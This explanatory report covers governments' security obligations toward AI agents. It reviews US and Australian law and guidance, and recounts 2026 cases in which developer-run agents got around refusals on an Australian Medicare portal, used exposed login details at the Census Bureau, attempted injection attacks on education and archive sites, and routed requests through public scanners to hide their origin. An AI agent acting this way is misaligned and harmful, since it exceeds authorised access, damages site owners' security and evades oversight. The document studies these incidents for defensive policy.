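# Security obligations of governments that deploy or face frontier AI agents

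## What AI agents are and what governments already owe

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as browsing the web, running code or calling other software, with little human direction at each step. Government departments run agents inside their own systems. They also face agents run by other people, which access the government's public websites and databases, sometimes against the wishes of whoever started them. The most capable agents are built on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. An agent's developer is the company that trains its model, not the agency or person that uses it.

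Most of governments' security obligations, whether they deploy AI agents or face them, come from rules that predate agents. General statutes and policies on information security require public bodies to assess risk, limit access, test their defences and report incidents, whether a person or a program causes the problem. The cyber agencies of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued their first joint guidance on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, only on 1 May 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises it in a client alert, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

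### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software, often called a harness, which gives the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes out a next step, such as a request to fetch a page, run a command, edit a file or fill in a form. The harness carries out that step, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it. The law firm Reed Smith, in its account of the joint guidance, lists an agent's parts as a model, an input stream, tools, permissions, external data sources, memory and an output stream.

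Permissions belong to the accounts, keys and networks that the harness uses, not to the model, and they determine what a proposed step can do. A written instruction such as "delete nothing", by contrast, is only more text for the model to process, and the model may propose the deletion anyway.

The same loop explains why an agent may try another route after a refusal. When a website returns "access denied", the harness passes that message to the model as one more result, and the model produces another step unless engineers have built in a rule that ends the task there. Developers commonly train models for this work by rewarding completed tasks, which favours another attempt after an error, such as trying a different address, a reworded query or a second set of credentials. This persistence is useful when a link is broken, but it can become unauthorised access when the site's owner intended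 the refusal. Unauthorised access means reaching data or functions without the owner's permission, whatever the visitor's purpose. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got around refusals on an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

A commercial accident shows the difference between instructions and permissions. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, a supplier of software to automotive businesses, that ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation. Crowell & Moring recount what appears to be the same event and add that the agent had standing instructions not to guess or run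 destructive commands. It deleted the database despite those instructions, which it could not have done without permission to run deletion commands.

Under the principle of least privilege, each account or agent gets only the permissions its task needs. Security engineers often pair this with zero trust, a design in which the system checks every request and trusts no user or program by default. Both ideas are older than agents, but agents make them more pressing because of prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows the text's instructions instead of its user's. This can work because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. If an agent that sorts letters from the public can also change payment records, a stranger could do damage with a single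 letter. Least privilege does not remove this weakness, but it limits what an attacker can gain from it.

### Four situations that need separating

Public argument tends to run together cases in which different people set the task and different people can switch the agent off.

When an agency deploys its own agent, officials choose it, give it accounts and can take them away. The danger comes from access the agency granted. According to Crowell & Moring, the joint guidance warns that an agent may gather more permissions over time than its role needs, take steps that are technically allowed but unsafe, and leave records too thin for anyone to reconstruct what it did. The May guidance is mostly about agents of this kind.

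**A developer's agent in training or testing.** A company gives an agent a task that involves the open internet, and the agent ends up on a government site, as in the Medicare case. People call an agent "rogue" when it takes harmful or unauthorised actions that neither its developer nor its user asked for. The government agency has no contract with the developer for the task and may not know about it. The agency sees web traffic, but the developer holds the record of what the agent was trying to do.

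A member of the public may ask an agent to look up a benefit or renew a licence. The person is entitled to the service, and the agent may be using the person's own login. The agency's main problem is verifying whether the account holder sent the agent and what the holder allowed it to do.

An **attacker's agent** carries out stages of an intrusion for a human, sometimes through software made for the purpose, known as an agentic offensive framework. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports the Australian government's concern that frontier models let malicious actors work faster, more cheaply and at greater scale. Intrusion is a familiar crime, but agents leave defenders less time to respond.

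A citizen's agent, a test agent and an attacker's agent may look alike to a server for the first few minutes, since each sends automated requests from a rented computer. An agent can also move from one group to another. A citizen's agent that works around a refusal is doing more than using a public service, and a successful prompt injection puts an agency's own agent under an attacker's control.

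### The United States

The main American statute is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). According to the U.S. Senate report on the bill, it aimed to clarify the roles of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and to move agencies from paperwork towards automated and continuous security.

Under FISMA, the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* requires the head of each federal agency to provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that could result from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The duty extends to systems that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf, so an agency that rents an AI agent from a company and gives it government data remains responsible for protecting that data. Each agency must also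 keep a security programme with periodic risk assessments, tests of its controls at least once a year and procedures for detecting and reporting incidents.

An agency must notify the federal incident centre, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) operates within Homeland Security, when an incident happens. If the incident is "major", a term the law leaves OMB to define, the agency must also tell committees of Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that it occurred. The agency then reports annually to Congress, OMB and others.

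The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, for whom CISA acts, issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must follow. OMB may revise or repeal a directive that departs from its own policies. If a known or reasonably suspected danger poses a substantial threat, the Secretary may issue an emergency directive requiring an agency to take any lawful action on a system, by the least intrusive means and for the shortest practicable period. Since 2021 the law has also allowed searches for threats inside federal systems without advance notice to the agency concerned. None of these powers covers national security systems. The most sensitive military and intelligence systems come under the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence instead.

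An agency that breaches FISMA faces scrutiny and pressure. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, evaluate most programmes every year, and Congress reads the reports. OMB enforces compliance and can use its control over technology budgets to do so. The two sections of the Code set no fine. They also place no duty on an outside company whose agent strays into an agency's website, because the company is not running a system for the government. Any duty on that company would have to come from another law.

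### Australia

Australia relies more on policy. Its Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) sets security rules for government people, information and resources. The current edition, which the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Annual Release* dates to 1 July 2026, added training on the use of AI. The framework binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", the departments and agencies that are legally part of the national government. In November 2024 the responsible minister directed the heads of these bodies to comply, in an order reproduced in Home Affairs' *Security of government business*. For government corporations and companies the framework is only "better practice", according to Home Affairs' *Entities that must follow the PSPF*. *Administration of the Revised Protective Security Policy Framework* traces the framework's indirect legal basis to the Public Governance, Performance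 and Accountability Act 2013, which requires heads of entities to govern in a way "not inconsistent" with government policy.

Two technical documents supply much of the detail, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency, writes both. The Information Security Manual is a broad framework that organisations can apply through their own risk management, and the PSPF turns it into an obligation by requiring entities to implement its principles effectively. The Essential Eight is a short list of measures:

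- patch applications
- patch operating systems
- use multi-factor authentication (at least two proofs of identity at login)
- restrict administrative privileges
- allow only approved programs to run
- restrict macros, the small programs inside Microsoft Office files
- remove or limit risky functions in everyday software
- keep regular backups

ASD grades each measure from Maturity Level 0 to Level 3, and an entity's weakest measure determines its overall grade. The list does not mention agents, but two of its items, privileges and backups, were central to the PocketOS deletion.

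Since 1 July 2022 the PSPF has required Level 2 across all of the Essential Eight, but compliance is poor. *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (Australian Signals Directorate [ASD], 2026) reports that 22 per cent of entities reached that level, compared with 15 per cent in 2024 and 25 per cent in 2023, before ASD's tougher standard of November 2023 took effect. Only 101 of the roughly 180 respondents were required to comply. Yet even if every entity at Level 2 was one of them, around 60 of the 101 would have missed a standard that had been compulsory for three years. Only 46 per cent of respondents met Level 2 on administrative privileges, the item closest to least privilege. Reported compliance is much higher under the PSPF's separate reporting, where 79 per cent of entities reported effective compliance in technology security (ASD, 2026). The two exercises use different models,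 and the Essential Eight figures are the better guide to whether particular controls are in place.

In June 2026, ASD began to develop the Essential Eight into a wider "Essentials" series (Gliddon 2026, *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series*).

Australian departments face no fines for failing to meet their security requirements. Each bound entity reports on its security to its minister and to Home Affairs, and the national auditor and parliamentary committees examine some entities. ASD gives help and advice but says it is not a regulator. Entities must report "significant or externally reportable" cyber incidents to ASD, which leaves room for judgement. The manual defines an incident as an unwanted or unexpected event that has compromised business operations or has a significant probability of doing so. If an agent reads a few restricted files without disrupting anything,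 that might not count as an incident.

### What binds and what only advises

Official texts on AI security often use the word "must", and the word carries very different weight depending on where it appears.

| Kind of rule | Where its force comes from | Examples | What follows if an agency ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | An act of the legislature | FISMA; Australia's 2013 governance Act | The agency breaks the law and answers to the legislature, auditors and sometimes courts |
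| Binding directive | An order under a power that a statute or policy grants | CISA's operational and emergency directives; PSPF Directions | The agency breaches the parent statute or policy as well as the order |
| Mandatory policy | The executive's instructions to its own bodies | OMB policies; PSPF requirements | Adverse reports, audit findings, pressure from ministers or the budget office |
| Voluntary guidance | The authority of the experts behind it | The May 2026 joint guidance; PSPF Guidelines | Nothing directly |

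The name of a government security document does not always show whether agencies must follow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Cybersecurity* lists binding operational directives under "guidance documents", although FISMA makes agency heads responsible for complying with them. Australia gives similar names to binding and non-binding documents. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, an entity's head must follow any Direction, and the department's secretary used one in February 2025 to bar products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from government systems. The department's *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* describes advisories as "guidance products", so the 2026 advisory on frontier AI restates existing duties but creates no new ones. Mandatory PSPF requirements are also less strict than they sound,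 because an entity may report one as "risk managed" instead of fully implemented.

Guidance can become binding on suppliers when a government writes it into their contracts. Crowell & Moring expected the joint document to influence American procurement, and pointed to a proposed contract clause that would require suppliers of AI to the government to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data.

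These general rules leave three questions in dispute. The first is whether an agent that nobody told to attack counts as a security threat. Agencies must protect their systems regardless of an intruder's intent, but much of the language of threat and crime depends on intent. The second is who must report an intrusion, and to whom. The established reporting duties fall on the agency, but the developer may be the only party that knows what happened. The third is whether agencies can detect and contain an agent in time, when many of them have not brought their defences up to the standard already required for older dangers.

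## The 2026 cases in which AI agents reached government systems

Most of the arguments over intent, reporting and detection stem from a handful of cases from the middle of 2026. In the most serious, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman report in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* that the Australian government knew of no earlier AI breach of a government system. In the American cases, agents mostly collected public information by improper means, or tried to break in and failed.

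The agents that OpenAI has acknowledged as its own were in training or evaluation at the time.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website where researchers look up totals, such as billing rates and the cost and use of medicines. It is an old system, separate from the systems that hold patients' records. Much of what the public knows about the break-in comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

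OpenAI had given the agent a research question about medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government body that publishes health statistics, and failed. Between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June, Canberra time, it moved on to the Medicare portal. It was still 18 June in the United States, so many reports give that date.

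The portal refused some of the agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that the agent "found a way around those blocks", and his deputy, Richard Marles, compared this to scaling a fence, according to Information Age. The agent found a flaw in the portal's public reporting page and used it to reach the server behind the page without an account or password. There it read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, which it read back.

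The test file did no known damage, but it should worry a security team more than any other detail, because it showed that the flaw allowed changes to the server as well as reading. A hostile visitor who found the same flaw might have done more with it. OpenAI told the press that the information accessed included "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Its email to Services Australia was more detailed and covered the program files, the settings and the test file.

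Based on its own review, OpenAI also told the agency that it had seen no sign of the model reaching patients' records, personal details or login credentials, deleting anything, or leaving itself a way back in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* gives further support on patient records, noting that the portal does not hold individual records. OpenAI is less able to vouch for whether the agent touched anything else on the government's side. Albanese said that the available evidence pointed to no broader compromise of the network, and ASD, the national cyber security agency, joined a forensic investigation to check.

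### How the news travelled

Nobody in the Australian government noticed the break-in. Albanese said the official investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI also missed the Medicare break-in at first. In July the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI began to search its old logs for similar behaviour. The search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, the security team had written up the Medicare case internally.

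OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Australia. It told ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI could have warned Australia about the flaw in the portal before it had a full account of what the agent had done, though some checking was reasonable, because a government will waste effort on a vague or mistaken alarm. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw in mid-September, which suggests that the portal had stayed exposed to anyone else who found it while OpenAI was investigating.

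At 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The email, about a "security vulnerability", described what the model had done and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Such an address would normally be used by an independent researcher who finds a bug, but OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own agent. Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice "unacceptable".

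There were further delays at Services Australia. Staff checked the inbox once a day and did not notice the email on the Thursday. A member of the cybersecurity team found it in the "daily sweep" at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the team began to triage it. After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the team started testing whether the reported flaw was real, and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". Staff were already working to repair and harden systems, and analysts at the agency's round-the-clock operations centre continued working overnight.

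On Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed the flaw using penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Services Australia reported the incident to ASD's cyber security centre that day and told Gallagher the same week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, which draws on reporting by ABC News. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only at the weekend, nine days after the email. By then, government staff were exchanging messages about whether OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

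Albanese announced the break-in in New York on 23 September (24 September in Canberra), after telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by phone that the company had taken "way too long". The public learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but different parts of it had different causes. The email came 83 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, the company seems not to have known what its agent had done, so a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened that period. Such a deadline could have shortened the remaining 29 days, after 12 August. The Australian government was responsible for the nine days it then took for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office, although a telephone call from OpenAI to a senior official would probably have saved several of them.

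OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it accepted that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation, and that it "should have handled our response better". It called this a new kind of cyber incident and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour, whether malicious or unintentional. It also promised stronger safeguards and help with the country's cyber defences.

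The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and Gallagher asked officials to move the portal's data to a newer, better-protected government site. Marles called the break-in "utterly unacceptable" and its impact "relatively minor".

### Three other Australian sites

Albanese said the agents might also have interacted with the websites of Victoria's health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and the AIHW. Marles said this contact appeared to have been "entirely normal" and to have involved only public information.

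That description understates what happened at the AIHW. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that investigates the behaviour of AI agents, published its own findings on the day of Albanese's announcement. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports that on 20 and 21 June, after ordinary requests had failed, agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the institute's data pages, but a firewall stopped them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), the agents then found another way around the site's controls on automated visitors and got the file they were after, which was public.

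Marles may therefore have been right about the information but wrong about the agent's conduct. A member of the public who wanted that file would have downloaded it or given up, without testing the site for security holes. OpenAI's apology also refers to unauthorised access to "websites", in the plural.

Information Age also gives a different date. It places the agent's failed attempt on the AIHW just before the Medicare break-in on 19 June, a day or more before the activity that Transluce found. Agents may have visited the institute more than once, which could explain the difference, since a developer often gives the same question to many copies of a model. Transluce's September findings include no hacking attempt on either of the state bodies, so Marles's account of those two has not been challenged in the same way.

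### What OpenAI found in its logs

On 25 September, two days after Albanese spoke, OpenAI published a first general account of its log review. It had originally treated the Hugging Face attack as a security problem. It now attributed the attack to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. "Misaligned" here means the models pursued their tasks in ways their developer did not want.

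The review found models that bypassed access controls, used login details or access keys left exposed online, or inserted commands into websites through fields meant for ordinary queries. It also found what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which models post material on other people's sites and leave the owners to clean it up. Some agents had used public wiki pages as shared message boards. Government sites appeared in the review partly because developers often direct research agents towards authoritative sources, such as official statistics.

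OpenAI first said that it had notified "dozens" of organisations. A week later the figure was more than 100, counting notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company had around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to go through and expected to need months. Altman conceded that the work had gone more slowly than he would have liked and said the company was ranking cases by severity.

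The number of notices is a poor measure of harm. OpenAI says a notice does not mean a security incident took place, and that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research on public pages. Recipients might conclude that the information was public on purpose and the visit harmless, or they might find a weakness to repair. OpenAI generally does not name the organisations it notifies and leaves them to decide whether to go public, so the list of known government cases depends partly on which agencies disclose their notices. The list also depends on OpenAI's judgement of its own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect.

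### The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau

OpenAI confirmed that its models had accessed publicly available information from two American agencies: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department. The sites were SEC.gov, Investor.gov and Census.gov, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*.

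The agents copied public information from the SEC. The Tribune's *OpenAI says its models interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways* reports that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, no changes to the agency's data or systems, and no sign of a compromise or a vulnerability. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report relaying the BBC, reports that the agents then published some of the SEC's data on another website, which OpenAI says it did not intend. Reposting public data can mislead people even when no system is breached, because readers who find official figures on an unofficial page cannot easily tell whether they are complete or current.

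The Census case is more borderline. An OpenAI agent came across login details that someone had left exposed on the internet and used them to get Census data, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, which relays the Washington Post's reporting. OpenAI accepted that the agent should not have used the login details. Gândul reports that the agents used tools meant for software developers to reach the information. The two accounts would be consistent if the login details were the kind programmers use to query a data service automatically.

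Reports also differ on what OpenAI said about the data. In most, the company said the Census data was public. In the account that Gulf News relays, it said only that the data was neither classified nor sensitive. That is a weaker claim, because governments hold plenty of unpublished material that is not secret. Either way, the agent used somebody else's access. Ordinary security practice treats that as a problem whatever data the login protects, because system owners rely on credentials to know who is using their systems.

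The findings about the SEC and the Census Bureau come from OpenAI, and the company is describing its own agents' conduct.

### Transluce's findings in public records

Outside researchers could see some of this activity because agents sent requests through free public services to get around limits on their internet access. These services included urlquery.net, which checks web addresses for signs of danger, and Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Both keep records that anyone can search. This routing also hides the visitor from the government agency, because the requests reach its server from the scanning service or archive instead of from the developer.

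Transluce traced one such trail to the US Department of Education (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*). On 17 June, about a day before the Medicare break-in, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the department's Civil Rights Data Collection, a public database about American schools. In one request, they tried to alter the site's database query to get past its normal filters. The attempt was rudimentary and failed. In the 40 seconds before the attempt, the agents had entered a series of odd values in the field that identifies a state, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

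However, the researchers could work out the likely task. The requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of research questions that Google published for testing AI models. The question asks which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in the 2017–18 school year. Answering it takes eight numbers, two for each state. Apparently nobody had asked the agents to hack anything, and they were probably being graded on whether they found the right state.

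It is less certain who ran them. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 per cent of those used the combination of search terms that the question calls for. This points to OpenAI but does not prove its involvement, because anyone can run a published test or put "oai" in a web address. Transluce told reporters that the agents appeared to originate from OpenAI, and the company said that it was investigating. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Transluce declined to blame OpenAI with confidence for either this attempt or a Canadian one, though the researchers' own text expresses that caution in its account of the Canadian case.

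Transluce told the Education Department about the event on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. A spokesperson replied that the department's reviews had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases".

The Canadian attempt was smaller. On 28 May and 9 June, agents sent 899 requests to the search page of Library and Archives Canada, apparently to find divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests were attempted attacks, all of which seem to have failed, and Canadian officials reported no sign of a compromise. The tactics resembled those of agents that Transluce had already linked to OpenAI.

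Cable and colleagues also describe agents using "aggressive tactics short of hacking" on many other American sites. The federal sites belonged to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the SEC and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the state sites belonged to agencies in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. The agents used these sites in ways their owners had not intended, sometimes violating written usage policies. The researchers found no instance of agents obtaining information that was not already public. They could not tie all of the activity to OpenAI, and the cases involving the Navy, the Justice Department and the CDC remain unattributed, according to Gulf News.

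Transluce's evidence has a potentially important gap because the researchers see only what the public services recorded in the open. They say they cannot rule out successful attacks through other channels. Urlquery.net lets people with accounts keep their scans private. According to Help Net Security, agents created a disposable email address on 14 June and used it to try to register for an account. If any of them succeeded, the later part of that record is missing.

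The earliest clear case the researchers found dates from 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics asked for the data directly, tried a service that turns web pages into text, and then built a more elaborate workaround. Weaker traces go back to November 2025, and similar activity continued until at least 16 September 2026. By May and June the agents were trying to break through defences. Cable and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned these habits over successive training runs, but add that the evidence fits this explanation without proving it. Harder questions or more capable models could have produced the same sequence.

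### A case with other developers' models

Until October, the recorded cases mainly involved OpenAI. A volunteer's post of 14 October, listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, describes models from three other families, MiniMax, GLM and Grok, on an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) site. During runs of public benchmarks, the models tried to register on the site and get past its checks for automated visitors. The post does not establish that any of them got past the checks.

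The post is a volunteer's work and deserves less weight than the two longer investigations. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that developers can always monitor their own agents and report what they do. Anyone with access to a model can run it on a public benchmark, so the company that trained the model may have had no part in the run and may have no log of it. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its own records, which may not be possible for a benchmark run by someone else.

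The table below counts the delay from the activity to the first notice known to have reached the agency.

| Site | Task | What the agents did | Non-public data? | Who noticed | Delay before notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Research medical spending | Got around refusals, read internal files and wrote a test file | Yes, but no sign of personal information | OpenAI | 83 days |
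| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Find health data | Probed for weaknesses, then fetched a file by another route | None known; the file was public | OpenAI and Transluce | Unknown |
| US Education Department | Apparently a benchmark question about schools | Sent over 200,000 requests, including a failed hacking attempt | No | Transluce | 100 days |
| US Census Bureau | Research during training or evaluation | Used login details found online | OpenAI says the data was not classified or sensitive | OpenAI | Unknown |
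| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Research during training or evaluation | Copied public data and reposted some of it | No, according to OpenAI | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Library and Archives Canada | Apparently to find old divorce records | Sent 899 requests, 13 of them attempted attacks | No sign of it | Transluce | Unknown |
| Other US federal and state sites | Apparently to retrieve public data | Queried sites aggressively, sometimes against usage policies | None found | Transluce | Unknown |
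| US Environmental Protection Agency | Benchmark questions | Tried to register and to pass checks for automated visitors | No successful bypass established | A Transluce volunteer | Unknown |

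## The view that ordinary security duties are enough

An agent can get into a government system only through an opening, such as an unpatched program, a stolen password or an account with more permissions than it needs. Human intruders have used the same openings for decades, and security engineers know how to close them. Cyber agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United States have therefore told government bodies to do familiar security work sooner. On this view, agents leave governments less time to do that work but don't require new kinds of duty.

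The approach works regardless of an agent's purpose, because a repaired server keeps out both a criminal's agent and a developer's stray test agent. The agency does not have to identify the agent first, wait for a developer to search its logs, or ask the legislature for new powers. The June cases also offer some support, since a firewall, a control much older than AI agents, stopped the attempted attack at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

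### Australia's advisory, action by action

By early June 2026, the Australian Department of Home Affairs had put the view that ordinary security duties are enough into PSPF Policy Advisory 001-2026. In *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), the department says that frontier AI increases the risk from known vulnerabilities, outdated systems and weak security habits, and brings on the consequences faster. It calls the result a "vulnerability storm" and considers consistent use of the security fundamentals the government's most effective defence.

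iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes the advisory as mandatory, but strictly only the PSPF requirements that it repeats are binding.

The advisory sets four immediate priorities, according to Digital Watch. Agencies should put compliance with the PSPF, the Information Security Manual and the Essential Eight first. They should confirm which executives are accountable for cyber risk, since a senior official may have to decide at short notice to take a public service offline. They should use the guidance that ASD and Home Affairs publish. They should also find and fix any material gaps that an attacker with AI could exploit. This is the hardest task because an agency can satisfy every item on a checklist and still have a vulnerability in its website.

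Home Affairs also highlights existing requirements on internet-facing systems, suppliers, patching, outdated technology, zero trust and gateways (the controlled connections between government networks and the internet). In an annex, ASD warns that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw is falling from days to hours.

New Zealand adopted the advisory for its own agencies on 4 June. *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), keeps the same four priorities but replaces the Australian rules with local ones. A companion plan, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI*, calls for agencies to secure their settings, fix vulnerabilities, and replace or isolate outdated systems in the short term. In the medium term, they are to rehearse for incidents and adopt AI for defence, and they are to redesign systems last.

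The plan breaks this down into 15 actions and matches them to controls in the government's security manual. Four have no matching control: detecting when a system's settings drift from the approved ones, and using AI defensively to test software, to assess systems and to monitor them. Existing rules therefore cover most of the plan but little of the part that involves AI.

Both governments also tell their agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected".

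More detailed guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate indicates how much faster familiar security work would have to go. The directorate asks organisations to list their internet-facing services every day, remove those they do not need, and patch flaws of every severity in the rest, automatically where a faulty patch would do little harm. It also asks boards to accept occasional brief outages of public services for repairs. None of these ideas is new, but a department that patches monthly and treats any outage as a failure would have to change how it works.

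### The Five Eyes warning

The heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) made a similar appeal on 22 June in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The statement is aimed at executives and boards in business and government, and is not binding.

The agency heads asked organisations to take five steps, which they said were "not new, but are now urgent". Organisations should cut unnecessary access and connections, asking whether each system needs to be exposed at all. They should also patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, limit who can reach critical systems, and prepare for breaches, assuming that some will happen. The head of ASD's cyber security centre was among the signatories. The Medicare break-in had happened three days earlier, and the Australian government did not yet know of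 it.

Cybersecurity Dive observed that the recommendations match what experts have been saying for decades. That is reassuring about the measures, but less so about relying on recommendations, because organisations that ignored the advice for decades may ignore it again.

The statement also departs from the advisory on the use of AI for defence. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies told defenders that they "must do the same" as adversaries who already use AI to move faster, whereas Australia and New Zealand left AI until after the fundamentals.

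### What CISA observed in American agencies

The best evidence that attackers are using agents on old weaknesses comes from CISA's alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used such frameworks, including ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike. The targets included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk points out that CISA did not give a number or name the federal agencies affected. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how often the attacks succeeded or how much damage they did.

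CISA found that attackers using the frameworks rely on the same tactics and target the same vulnerabilities as before, but can reach more organisations and try more routes into each one. This finding concerns people who use these tools to attack on purpose. It does not cover agents that attack without being told to, although the methods OpenAI found in its own logs are also old.

Five of the ten actions that CISA urges are meant to reduce exposure:

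- Take systems off the internet where possible, and protect the rest by other means.
- Apply security updates promptly, starting with the highest risks, and consider removing a system that cannot have the update.
- Adopt multi-factor authentication that resists phishing (attempts to trick people into giving up their logins), and retire older login methods.
- Apply least privilege, so that public-facing equipment and software accounts reach only the internal resources they need.
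- Divide networks into segments, so that an intruder in one part cannot move freely into the others.

To improve detection, the alert recommends that organisations copy their logs to a separate, protected platform, where an intruder cannot easily tamper with them, and watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. It also recommends that they rehearse incident plans, decide in advance who may contain an attack, and practise preserving evidence. The alert is advisory, but for patching it refers readers to a directive that binds federal civilian agencies.

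### How Binding Operational Directive 26-04 ranks updates

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, replacing two older directives on patching. CISA (2026) said it did so partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack on unpatched systems. Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August and must meet the directive's deadlines from 7 December, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use.

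The directive ranks each flaw by the answers to four questions. Is the affected system exposed to the public internet? Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used? Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to breaking in? Does a successful attack give partial or total control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers, and the table below condenses them.

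| In the KEV catalogue? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
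| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

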